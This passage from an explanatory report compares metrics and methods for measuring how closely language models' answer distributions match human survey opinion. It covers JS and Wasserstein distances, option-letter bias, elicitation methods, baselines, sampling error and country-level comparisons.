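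The order of the baselines is less stable too. It changes with the metric in three of the eight combinations of model and question set. The largest change is for Mistral-7B on VITAL:

| Method | JS distance | Wasserstein | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.3276 | 0.2753 | 0.2840 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.3574 | 0.2857 | 0.3065 |
| Direct prompting | 0.3645 | 0.2847 | 0.2988 |
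| Chain of thought | 0.3862 | 0.2754 | 0.3039 |

Under JS distance, Modular Pluralism is the best of the three baselines and chain of thought is the worst. Under Wasserstein distance, their order reverses, and chain of thought comes within 0.0001 of the proposed method. That gap is probably noise, since the JS distance for chain of thought had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs.

Besides the order of the answer options, this reversal could also come from how Wu and colleagues handle "don't know" answers and refusals. They remove these before computing Wasserstein, so a method that gives them too often does better under Wasserstein than under JS. Chain of thought also beats Modular Pluralism under the hybrid, so treating unordered options as a scale doesn't fully explain the reversal.

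In the appendix's figures, the choice of metric changes whether equal or population weighting is better in only one of the eight combinations, Phi-3.5 on VITAL. Equal weighting is better in seven combinations under JS and in six under each of the other metrics, always by less than 0.01. Yet the appendix attributes most of the changes in rank to the choice between the two weightings.

A further test includes Prompts to Proxies, a method that learns from survey data how to weight a set of simulated respondents. The proposed method beats it on all four models under all three metrics, although under Wasserstein the gap is only 0.004 for Phi-3.5 and 0.005 for Qwen3-14B. Whether Prompts to Proxies beats Modular Pluralism depends heavily on the metric:

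| Model | JS: Proxies / Modular | Wasserstein: Proxies / Modular | Hybrid: Proxies / Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.360 / 0.305 | 0.223 / 0.208 | 0.349 / 0.251 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.320 / 0.313 | 0.178 / 0.197 | 0.313 / 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.305 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.187 | 0.291 / 0.239 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.290 / 0.315 | 0.169 / 0.190 | 0.278 / 0.245 |

Prompts to Proxies wins on three of the four models under Wasserstein and on none under the hybrid. On Qwen3-14B it wins under both JS and Wasserstein but loses under the hybrid. This can happen because the hybrid uses JS only for the nominal questions and Wasserstein only for the ordinal ones. A method can have the better average under each metric and still do worse on the questions for which the hybrid uses that metric.

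However, the hybrid scores for Prompts to Proxies are unusually close to its JS distances. They are within 0.014 on all four models, whereas every other method in this test has a hybrid score at least 0.038 below its JS distance. Since the hybrid and JS differ only on ordinal questions, the JS and Wasserstein distances of Prompts to Proxies would have to be nearly equal on those questions. That might be a real feature of its errors or a mistake in the calculation, so this reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it.

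### Rankings of models in three answer formats

The rankings of the models themselves can also change. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compares three small tuned models with the US public on 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA. The models answer in three formats. They choose a lettered option, rate their agreement with each option separately, or reply in free text, which another model then matches to one of the options. Lower distances mean a closer fit:

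| Format | Metric | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | Wasserstein | 0.203 | 0.226 | 0.246 |
| Lettered options | JS distance | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Ratings | Wasserstein | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Ratings | JS distance | 0.305 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| Free text | Wasserstein | 0.249 | 0.272 | 0.271 |
| Free text | JS distance | 0.508 | 0.475 | 0.548 |

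With free text, Mistral is closest to the public under Wasserstein and Llama is closest under JS. The two models' 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap under either metric, so noise in the models' answers alone doesn't explain the change in ranking. But the intervals come from resampling those answers, so they don't show whether different questions would give the same result.

The study's average of the two metrics for free text is 0.379 for Mistral and 0.373 for Llama, with overlapping intervals. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the models were about equally good, but each model clearly outperforms the other on one metric.

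With lettered options, Mistral leads under Wasserstein but ties with Llama under JS. The paper's claim that Mistral is best aligned in both formats therefore holds only under Wasserstein.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Wasserstein distance treats every question as a scale, but only about 40 per cent of these questions have clearly ordered options.

A second difference is that the JS distance includes refusals and Wasserstein doesn't. The refusal category, which also contains replies that matched none of the options, accounts for about 5 per cent of Mistral's free-text replies and 1.6 per cent of Llama's. This would favour Llama under JS, although the effect of refusals is modest according to the paper.

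Both metrics rank the three models in the same order on the ratings format, and both show all three closer to the public than in the other formats. But this improvement comes partly from how the researchers convert ratings into probabilities. They average the ratings for each option and rescale the averages to add up to one. A model that fully agrees with one option and half agrees with two others gets a distribution of 50/25/25, even if it would always choose the first option when it had to pick.

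### Metrics that are bound to agree

Agreement between two metrics is weak evidence if their formulas are closely related. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They conclude that popular models generally match public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresent religious views, especially those of minorities. Their main metrics are JS divergence and the Hellinger distance, which has this formula:

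H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(y) Q(y)))

Like JS, the Hellinger distance ignores the order of the options, is symmetric and remains finite when a probability is zero. On any question, the JS divergence in nats is between 69 and 100 per cent of the squared Hellinger distance, so the two metrics can rank two models differently on a question only if the larger JS divergence is less than about 1.44 times the smaller.

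On the invented question with a polarised public, the Hellinger distance is 0.45 for the centrist model, 0.27 for the one-sided model and 0.23 for the model that omits an option. The JS divergence ranks the models in the same order. The two metrics can more easily produce different rankings when scores are averaged over many questions, because the Hellinger distance, unlike the JS divergence, includes a square root.

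If both metrics show a gap on religious questions, we learn little about whether the gap depends on ignoring the order of the options. Wasserstein would be a better test on questions with graded answers, because it might show that the models mostly choose a neighbouring answer.

### Averages and distributions

The mean squared difference and KL divergence are much less closely related. Libovický used both to compare four tuned models with the US public. Each model answered in English, either with a number alone or with its reasoning first. These are the results with sampling, including a third measure that concerns correlations between questions:

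| Model and prompt | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
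| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| EuroLLM 9B, reasoning first | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |

The first two measures produce the same winner. On both, giving the reasoning first improves the fit of Mistral, Llama and Qwen but worsens that of EuroLLM. Further down the table, their rankings differ even where scores are not close. With reasoning first, EuroLLM's mean squared difference is about twice Llama's, but its KL divergence is a third lower.

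Across all set-ups, countries and languages, the Pearson correlation between the two measures is 0.465. This coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the numbers, is higher at 0.717. The Pearson correlation also varies by model: it is 0.832 for Mistral but only 0.276 for Llama.

Some disagreement may come from too few samples. Libovický found that the mean squared difference needed about 100 samples to stabilize, while KL needed several hundred. Many earlier studies used between one and ten, so two of them could have ranked models differently by chance even with the same metric.

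### Correlations between questions

All the metrics so far score each question separately, so they don't measure whether the model combines opinions the way people do. Suppose the public splits 50/50 on each of two policies, and everyone who supports one opposes the other. A model that answers each question with a separate coin toss matches both distributions exactly, so its distance is zero under all of these metrics. But it supports both policies a quarter of the time, which no respondent does.

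Distributional pluralism is defined over the answers to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't require a model to reproduce these combinations. But they matter if researchers use the model in place of survey respondents, for example to study whether religious people hold different views on family life.

Libovický measures the combinations of answers with the self-correlation distance. The model answers the whole questionnaire in each conversation, and each conversation counts as one respondent. For every pair of questions, Libovický computes the correlation between the answers, once across the model's conversations and once across human respondents. The distance summarises the differences between the two resulting tables of correlations in one number.

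Between pairs of countries, the self-correlation distance ranges from 0.64 (China and Germany) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Mistral with reasoning first scores best on both of the other measures, but its distance from the US public is 1.62, and only two of the eight set-ups in the table are further away. Its opinions are also much more strongly correlated with one another overall than those of Americans (2.80 against 1.66).

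If the American figure of 1.66 and Mistral's distance of 1.62 from the US public are on the same scale, a model whose answers were completely unrelated to each other would be at most 1.66 from the US public. Mistral would then reproduce the American pattern barely better than that model.

Libovický says that the models' distances from people consistently exceed those between human populations. This is true of all eight set-ups for the United States, but the detailed results contain exceptions for other countries. Llama, answering in English with a number only, is 0.93 from China and 0.95 from Germany. These low values don't necessarily mean that Llama has captured how opinions in China or Germany are related. Correlations in those countries are weaker, so a model whose answers showed no pattern would be at most 1.13 from China and 1.11 from Germany.

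Whether better scores on individual questions come with a worse correlation structure depends on the model. For Mistral, the mean squared difference and the self-correlation distance have a correlation of −0.657, so when one improves, the other tends to get worse. The correlation is also negative for Llama (−0.368), but positive for EuroLLM (0.279) and Qwen (0.120).

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* finds a similar reversal between two ways of making a model represent a group. Both use Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Persona prompting tells the model to answer as a member of the group, such as a German or a conservative. OpinionGPT trains Phi-3 further on posts from Reddit forums where members of the group answer questions. The study covers ten groups and 193 questions from the World Values Survey, with 500 sampled answers to each question.

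On individual questions, OpinionGPT does better than persona prompting. Its answers are closer to the real ones than unmodified Phi-3's for all ten groups, while persona prompting achieves this for nine. OpinionGPT also improves on Phi-3 by more than persona prompting does for eight of the groups. However, OpinionGPT often overstates the disagreement within a group, while persona prompting understates it.

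To measure structure, the researchers average each group's answers to each question and check which questions' averages rise and fall together across the ten groups. Each correlation is based on only ten averages, and some groups overlap, since a German man belongs to two. Libovický instead correlates the answers of individual respondents.

The study then compares the models' correlations with the human ones using two metrics. The Pearson correlation measures whether pairs of questions that are more correlated in the human answers are also more correlated in the model's answers, and the root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far the model's correlations are from the human ones. A good model has a high Pearson correlation and a low RMSE.

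| | Pearson, single questions | RMSE, single questions | Pearson, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human data with the links between questions removed | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

When the researchers group the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting is better by both measures. On single questions, persona prompting is better by Pearson correlation but OpinionGPT is better by RMSE, so the choice of metric matters for structure as well.

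This happens because exaggerating every correlation by the same factor doesn't lower the Pearson score. Suppose the true correlations for two pairs of questions are 0.2 and −0.2. A model that produces 0.8 and −0.8 has a perfect Pearson correlation but an RMSE of 0.6. A model that produces −0.01 and 0.01 gets both directions wrong and has a Pearson correlation of −1, but its RMSE is only 0.21. Pearson is better for researchers who want to know which opinions go together, and RMSE for those who need to know how strongly. By either measure, both methods' scores are much closer to the score for data with no links between questions than to the score for one half of the human sample compared with the other.

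## What does a small distance show?

A model can be close to a group's answers without having learned anything about the group. Suppose a model has no information about a yes-or-no question and answers 50/50. Its total variation distance is 0 from a group that splits 50/50 and 0.3 from a group that splits 80/20. Since the model has no information about either group, its scores differ only because the groups answer differently.

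A distance therefore needs a baseline, which is the distance that a simpler answerer or another group of people would have on the same questions. Hong and colleagues point out that without a baseline, only extreme values are easy to interpret, and that the choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as representative.

### 43 models and the US census

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of ignorance could explain much of what earlier survey scores seemed to show. They asked 43 models 25 census questions from the 2019 American Community Survey and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

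Some questions split the human answers much more evenly than others. The population divides almost equally by sex but very unevenly on the question about giving birth. In contrast, the entropy of any one model's answers is similar from question to question, which suggests that the answers depend mainly on something other than the content.

Part of the explanation was that models favoured the option labelled "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the average probability that a model gives to "A" across different orders of the options, minus the probability that an unbiased model would give it. On a two-option question, a model that always picks "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on "A". Tuned models were about as biased as base models. When the researchers replaced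 the label "B" with "I", small models favoured "I", possibly because both "A" and "I" often begin English sentences. Less familiar labels such as "R" and "S" reduced the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions in the list.

This bias can determine which population a model seems to represent. Reversing "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, a 2019 model, appear to represent a population with far too many women.

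To correct for a model's bias toward particular option letters, the researchers asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 whatever it stands for. The model then gives "male" 0.9 when "male" is listed first and 0.1 when "female" is listed first, for an average of 0.5. Averaging removes the bias, and if nothing else influenced the answer, it leaves an even split.

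That is roughly what happened to the base models. After the correction, their entropy was close to the maximum on every question, regardless of the model's size. Tuned models varied more between questions but did not consistently move towards the census, except above 70 billion parameters, where tuning clearly reduced the KL divergence from the census. On average, every model was still closer to a uniform answerer, which gives each option the same probability, than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 matched the census best, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only six of the 25 questions.

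### Why evenly divided groups seem closest

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, the ranking of groups by distance mostly reflects how evenly each group is divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. They did not test OpenAI's models on those surveys because of the cost. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Those groups' answers are the closest to uniform within the categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, give the answers furthest from uniform within the categories of age and marital status.

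Three tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not follow the pattern on the American opinion questions before the correction for option order. Their initial training used the most computing power of any models in that comparison, so the effect may weaken as models improve.

The effect can also hide real learning. Suppose group X splits 55/45 on a question and group Y splits 90/10. A uniform answerer is 0.05 from X and 0.40 from Y. A second model has learned something about Y and answers 70/30, so its distance from Y is 0.20, half that of the uniform answerer. But its distance from X is 0.15, so ranking the groups by distance would still put X first.

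Each distance is more informative when compared with the uniform answerer's distance from the same group. The second model is half as far from Y as the uniform answerer is, but three times as far from X. These ratios become unstable when a group's answers are nearly uniform, because the denominator approaches zero, so it is safer to report both distances than the ratio alone.

Groups with equal entropy can be at different distances from a uniform answerer if the metric accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose that, on a four-point scale, one public splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", and another between "strongly agree" and "agree". The uniform answerer's total variation distance is 0.5 from both, but its normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.17 from the first and 0.33 from the second. Under Wasserstein, a model with no information is therefore closer to groups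 whose opinions are balanced around the middle of the scale.

An overconfident model produces the opposite bias. If it always answers "yes", it is 0.2 from a group that splits 80/20 in favor of "yes" and 0.5 from one that splits 50/50. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's Wasserstein distance from people was larger on questions where people disagreed more, as one would expect if its answers were too concentrated. Wu and Bodhwani warn that high entropy in a model's answers may reflect either real disagreement or uncertainty, while a concentrated distribution is appropriate when the population agrees.

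### Mongolia in second place

The problem persists in newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to state the percentage of people who would choose each answer to World Values Survey questions, without specifying a country. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, Mongolia was the second-closest to the model's percentages by normalised Wasserstein distance, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. Mongolia's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and the model's stated percentages also tend to be flat.

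Liu and colleagues do not rule out that the model's opinions really resemble those of Mongolians. But Mongolia fell to tenth place when they used a weighted average of the stated percentages and the model's more concentrated token probabilities, instead of the stated percentages alone. Across six models, Mongolia dropped an average of 11.3 places, more than any other country, while the Netherlands rose 15.2 and Germany 12.2.

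A sharper distribution is bound to reduce the advantage of evenly divided countries, so the change alone doesn't show that the new ranking is better. As an outside check, Liu and colleagues compared the scores with each model's accuracy on questions about everyday culture in 11 countries. The correlation was higher with the weighted average than with stated percentages in ten of 12 comparisons. The sample of countries is small, and some of the differences were as small as 0.001, but the result suggests that flat percentages had distorted the ranking.

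### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

How evenly a model's answers are spread depends heavily on the elicitation method. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

- They read the token probabilities of the answer letters.
- They asked the model to write a sequence of 30 answers, such as "ABBBA…", as if 30 people were responding.
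- They asked it to state the percentage for each option.

The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompts told the models which group to represent, sometimes with examples of that group's answers to other questions. Averaged over the three datasets, the total variation distances were:

| Source of the answer distribution | Distance from the human answers |
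|---|---|
| 30 random draws from the true human distribution | 0.115 |
| Stated percentages, five models | 0.226 to 0.291 |
| Sequence of 30 answers, five models | 0.278 to 0.328 |
| Uniform answerer | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities, three models | 0.455 to 0.550 |

All three models did worse than a uniform answerer when scored on token probabilities, but every model did better than one when scored on stated percentages. The method also changed which model looked best. GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 when both stated percentages (a distance of 0.229 against 0.291), but further away when the researchers read token probabilities (0.550 against 0.455).

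GPT-4's token probabilities were mostly too concentrated. When Meister and colleagues flattened them with temperature scaling, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment reduced Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so excessive concentration can't fully explain every model's distance.

A simpler experiment separated the skill of producing a distribution from knowledge of the group. The researchers told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate the coin. The model's token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the odds it was given, but the sequences it wrote and the percentages it stated were much closer.

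On the survey questions, the distance was between 9 per cent (GPT-3.5) and 44 per cent (Anthropic's Opus) higher when models wrote a sequence of answers than when they stated percentages. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of this gap comes from the limit of 30 answers, which would give even a perfect sampler a distance of 0.115. The limit adds less than that to the models' distances, because random errors add less to a distance that is already large.

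### What has changed since 2024

Later work also found a gap between describing a distribution and producing it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer "A" 70 per cent of the time and "B" 30 per cent. It answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70/30.

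They then tested 100 OpinionQA questions. In the usual method for simulating a survey, the model answers as 100 invented people with different demographic traits, and the researchers count the answers. The resulting distance from the real survey was 0.46. Asking the model once for the population's percentages reduced the distance to 0.22. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, the simulated people gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the combinations of person and question.

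Tuning increased the models' average distance from the requested distribution on a set of simple sampling tasks. The distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the distance increased at every stage after the base model. The base models weren't reliable either. These comparisons only cover small models.

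Jang and colleagues reduced the survey distance from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This improvement might partly be a move towards uniform answers, because Meister and colleagues found almost the same distance, 0.363, for an answerer that spreads its answers evenly across the options, although on different questions. Jang and colleagues checked for this with two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With varied prompts, each model's answers were closer to the percentages it stated than to uniform (0.291 against 0.360, and 0.375 against 0.448). Varying the prompt therefore seems to recover some of the model's knowledge as well as flattening its answers.

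The better method depends on the type of model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models had a lower Wasserstein distance when they stated a distribution than when they produced one through repeated answers. Models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on repeated answers and last on stated distributions.

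Stated percentages can also look accurate even when the model rarely gives the answers they describe. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, relied on stated percentages because of Meister and colleagues' results. In *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers found that the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on an average of 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions across three models. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three other sets of questions, the average entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for people.

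The disagreement can be larger when there are many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model about travel destinations, with about 300 airports to choose from. The JS divergence between its repeated single choices and its stated distribution was between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on the sampling settings.

Distributional pluralism concerns the answers a model gives, so a model that correctly states a 70/30 split but always answers "A" is not distributionally pluralistic. Its stated split would still help a survey designer estimate public opinion. A good score from stated percentages is evidence that the model can estimate a group's opinions, but only repeated answers or token probabilities can show whether it reproduces the group's disagreement.

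### People as a baseline

Beating a uniform answerer is a low standard, so some researchers compare models with people. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how various groups of Americans had answered the opinion and book questions. The workers' guesses had an average distance of 0.250 from the groups' answers, and GPT-4's stated percentages were closer, at 0.204. The researchers did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to guess their political opponents' opinions poorly, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

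The distance between two human groups, which OpinionQA also uses, gives a sense of scale. If Democrats and Republicans are 0.15 apart on a set of questions and a model is 0.20 from Democrats, then Republicans match Democrats better than the model does. But this baseline grows when researchers select questions on which groups disagree, as Meister and colleagues did for two of their datasets, so the same model error looks smaller by comparison. Disagreement between annotators is another possible baseline.

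A further test is whether the model's answers differ between groups as people's do. A uniform answerer fails this test because it gives every group the same answers. In Jang and colleagues' survey simulation, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas had the same direction as the real gap on 64 per cent of questions, and on 76 per cent after they varied the prompts. Matching the direction of the real gap is better evidence that a model represents the two parties than a small distance from either one.

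Human data can also provide a baseline that requires no understanding of individuals. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) randomly shuffles the real answers among respondents. The shuffled answers match the overall distribution perfectly but are no longer matched to the people who gave them. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compares models with a marginal baseline, which uses only the overall spread of human answers. On questions about quantities, the models approximated people's average answers well, but their distributions were worse than the baseline's.

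### How much distance comes from chance

Even a perfect model will usually score above zero if researchers estimate its distribution from a limited number of answers. Suppose the true split is 50/50 and a model with exactly those probabilities gives 30 answers. It has only about a 14 per cent chance of giving 15 of each, and the expected total variation distance is about 0.07.

For n independent answers, the expected distance from the true distribution is approximately:

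E[TV] ≈ Σ √(p(y)(1 − p(y)) / 2πn)

With 30 answers and a 50/50 split, sampling error in each of the two options adds about 0.036 to the expected distance. With four equally common options, sampling error alone produces an expected distance of about 0.13, close to the 0.115 that Meister and colleagues measured on their questions. Halving this error requires four times as many answers. Averaging over more questions does not reduce it, because distances are never negative and so the errors can't cancel out.

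Very small samples can therefore distort a comparison between elicitation methods. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds one of its distributions from five sampled answers and compares it with stated percentages. Five answers can't divide equally between two options, so if the correct distribution is 50/50, a model that truly splits 50/50 would be at least 0.1 away from it, and 0.19 away on average. A model that stated "50/50" would have a distance of zero.

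Small human samples add the same kind of error, so a model seems to represent small groups worse than large ones even if it represents both equally well. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each distance with a noise floor, the distance expected even from a perfect model. It estimates the floor from a formula and checks it by randomly splitting a group's respondents in half and measuring the distance between the halves. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) limits the problem by estimating the human distributions from the full survey, although it tests the models on only about 100 respondents per question.

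Sampling error also limits claims about small differences between populations. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of how well models track cultural change, simulated pairs of 500-person samples from the same distribution. The median distance within a pair was 0.016 on the benchmark's own measure, and a distance of 0.03 could also arise by chance.

Comparing two random halves of the human sample shows how much a model could improve. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked questions by their average answer. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.98, while an untrained model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the survey, so sampling error explains little of the model's error. For differences by ideology, the correlation between the two halves was only 0.35. One model trained on earlier survey data had a correlation of 0.47 with a half-sample,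 which can exceed 0.35 because the model's prediction contains no sampling error. A perfect prediction would reach about 0.59, the square root of 0.35.

### Statistical significance and the size of a difference

Hong and colleagues propose replacing the judgement that a distance is "large" with a significance test. Their null hypothesis is that the human and model answers to a question come from the same distribution. They pool all the answers, randomly relabel them as "human" or "model" while keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the relabellings produce a difference as large as the real one, they reject the null hypothesis.

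They applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, telling the model which demographic group to represent. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75 per cent of the questions. If the model had matched a group perfectly, chance alone would have produced rejections on about 5 per cent. Rejections were more common on questions where people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the test rejected a match for nearly every group. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method applies to any model whose answers researchers can sample.

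When a test rejects a match, a difference probably exists, but it may be very small. Hong and colleagues also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. On a two-option question, this gap equals the total variation distance. With 100 human and 100 model answers, the test rejects a match only if the gap exceeds about 0.19, but with 10,000 of each, it rejects a gap of 0.02. A model that answers 52/48 could therefore fail against an evenly divided public in a large study, while a model that answers 65/35 could pass in a small one.

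A model's rejection rate therefore depends partly on sample size. Researchers can easily generate more model answers, which makes the test more sensitive without any change in the model. No model is likely to match a public exactly, so almost any model would fail with a large enough sample.

The result also depends on which hypothesis the researchers test. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, using language models in place of people. The models often reproduced the original findings, such as that sellers in an auction set a higher minimum price when there are more bidders. But the spread of the models' decisions frequently differed from that of people's decisions. A model can get the direction of an effect right even if all its simulated sellers choose nearly the same price for a given number of bidders.

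To show that a model is close enough to a group, researchers can choose the largest acceptable distance before they see the results, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the distance falls below it. A small sample widens the interval, which makes it harder for a model to pass. The acceptable distance depends on the use. An error of 0.05 may not matter when a survey designer is looking for confusing questions, but it could reverse the forecast of a close referendum.

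## How do scores change between a national public and the world's population?

The same set of model answers can match one country well and the world badly, or the reverse. On the GlobalOpinionQA question about a good democracy and a strong economy, for example, Anthropic's 2023 model almost never chose "a strong economy". Durmus and colleagues report much higher shares for the United States, Turkey and Russia, and those shares vary widely.

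Suppose these three countries were the whole world. If each country counts equally, the share preferring a strong economy is 57.7 per cent. If each counts in proportion to its population (roughly 340 million, 85 million and 145 million), the share is about 53 per cent, because the United States, where that share is lowest, has 60 per cent of the people.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each target and three models. One is Anthropic's, and the other two are hypothetical and choose "a strong economy" 45 and 65 per cent of the time.

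| Reference population | Share choosing "a strong economy" | Gap, 2023 model (1.35%) | Gap, model at 45% | Gap, model at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 47 | 4 | 16 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 82 | 38 | 18 |
| All three, by population | 53.0% | 52 | 8 | 12 |
| All three, countries equal | 57.7% | 56 | 13 | 7 |

Anthropic's model does badly against every target. The ranking of the other two models depends on the target. The model at 45 per cent is the better match for the United States, Turkey and the three countries weighted by population. The model at 65 per cent is better for Russia and the three countries weighted equally. The two "world" targets therefore rank these two models differently, even though they use the same survey answers.

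### American groups in OpinionQA

The first large results concerned groups within one country and used models that are now long out of date. Santurkar and colleagues measured how close each of nine models and 60 demographic groups was to the US public. Every group was closer to the public than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

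This comparison favours large groups because a group's own answers are included in the public's. A group that makes up half the public is half as far from the whole public as it is from the other half. But this advantage is negligible for small groups, and they also score better than every model.

The groups that a model matched best differed between base and tuned models. These are the OpinionQA similarity scores for two models from OpenAI and two from AI21 Labs, where 1 is a perfect match:

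| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
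| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, although the near-uniform answers of base models could explain much of that. The tuned text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people on high incomes, and OpenAI's tuned models also matched well-educated people better than others. However, text-davinci-003 scored lower than the base model davinci for every group in the table, by 0.05 for liberals and 0.11 for very conservative people. Liberals therefore ranked first because the other political groups matched even less well, not because tuning brought the model closer to liberals.

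AI21's tuned model did not show this shift and was still closest to moderates and to the lowest income group, so tuning doesn't always favour the same people. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the crowd workers OpenAI described in a 2022 paper, many of whom were young and had a college degree. They add that this resemblance does not establish the cause of the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

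The group closest to a model also varied by subject. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives than to liberals, so a survey with more questions about religion could have made it look more conservative.

### Countries in GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues found that Anthropic's model was closest to the publics of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They think this is probably because the model learned mostly from English text and from the ratings of people in North America. They did not test this by training a second model on different data.

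When the model was asked how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers became most similar to that country's on average. On some questions it overshot. For example, about 31 per cent of Russians said sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a Russian, so it went from 30 points below the Russian figure to 43 points above it.

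Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used the same dataset to compare models before and after tuning. They chose the country with the most answers from each of seven regions and measured how much better each model matched the United States than the other six. For Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, the American lead changed as follows:

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
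|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Before tuning, all the models tested were closer to Nigeria than to the United States, and afterwards all were closer to the United States. Tuning did not significantly change the United States' lead over Germany and Australia.

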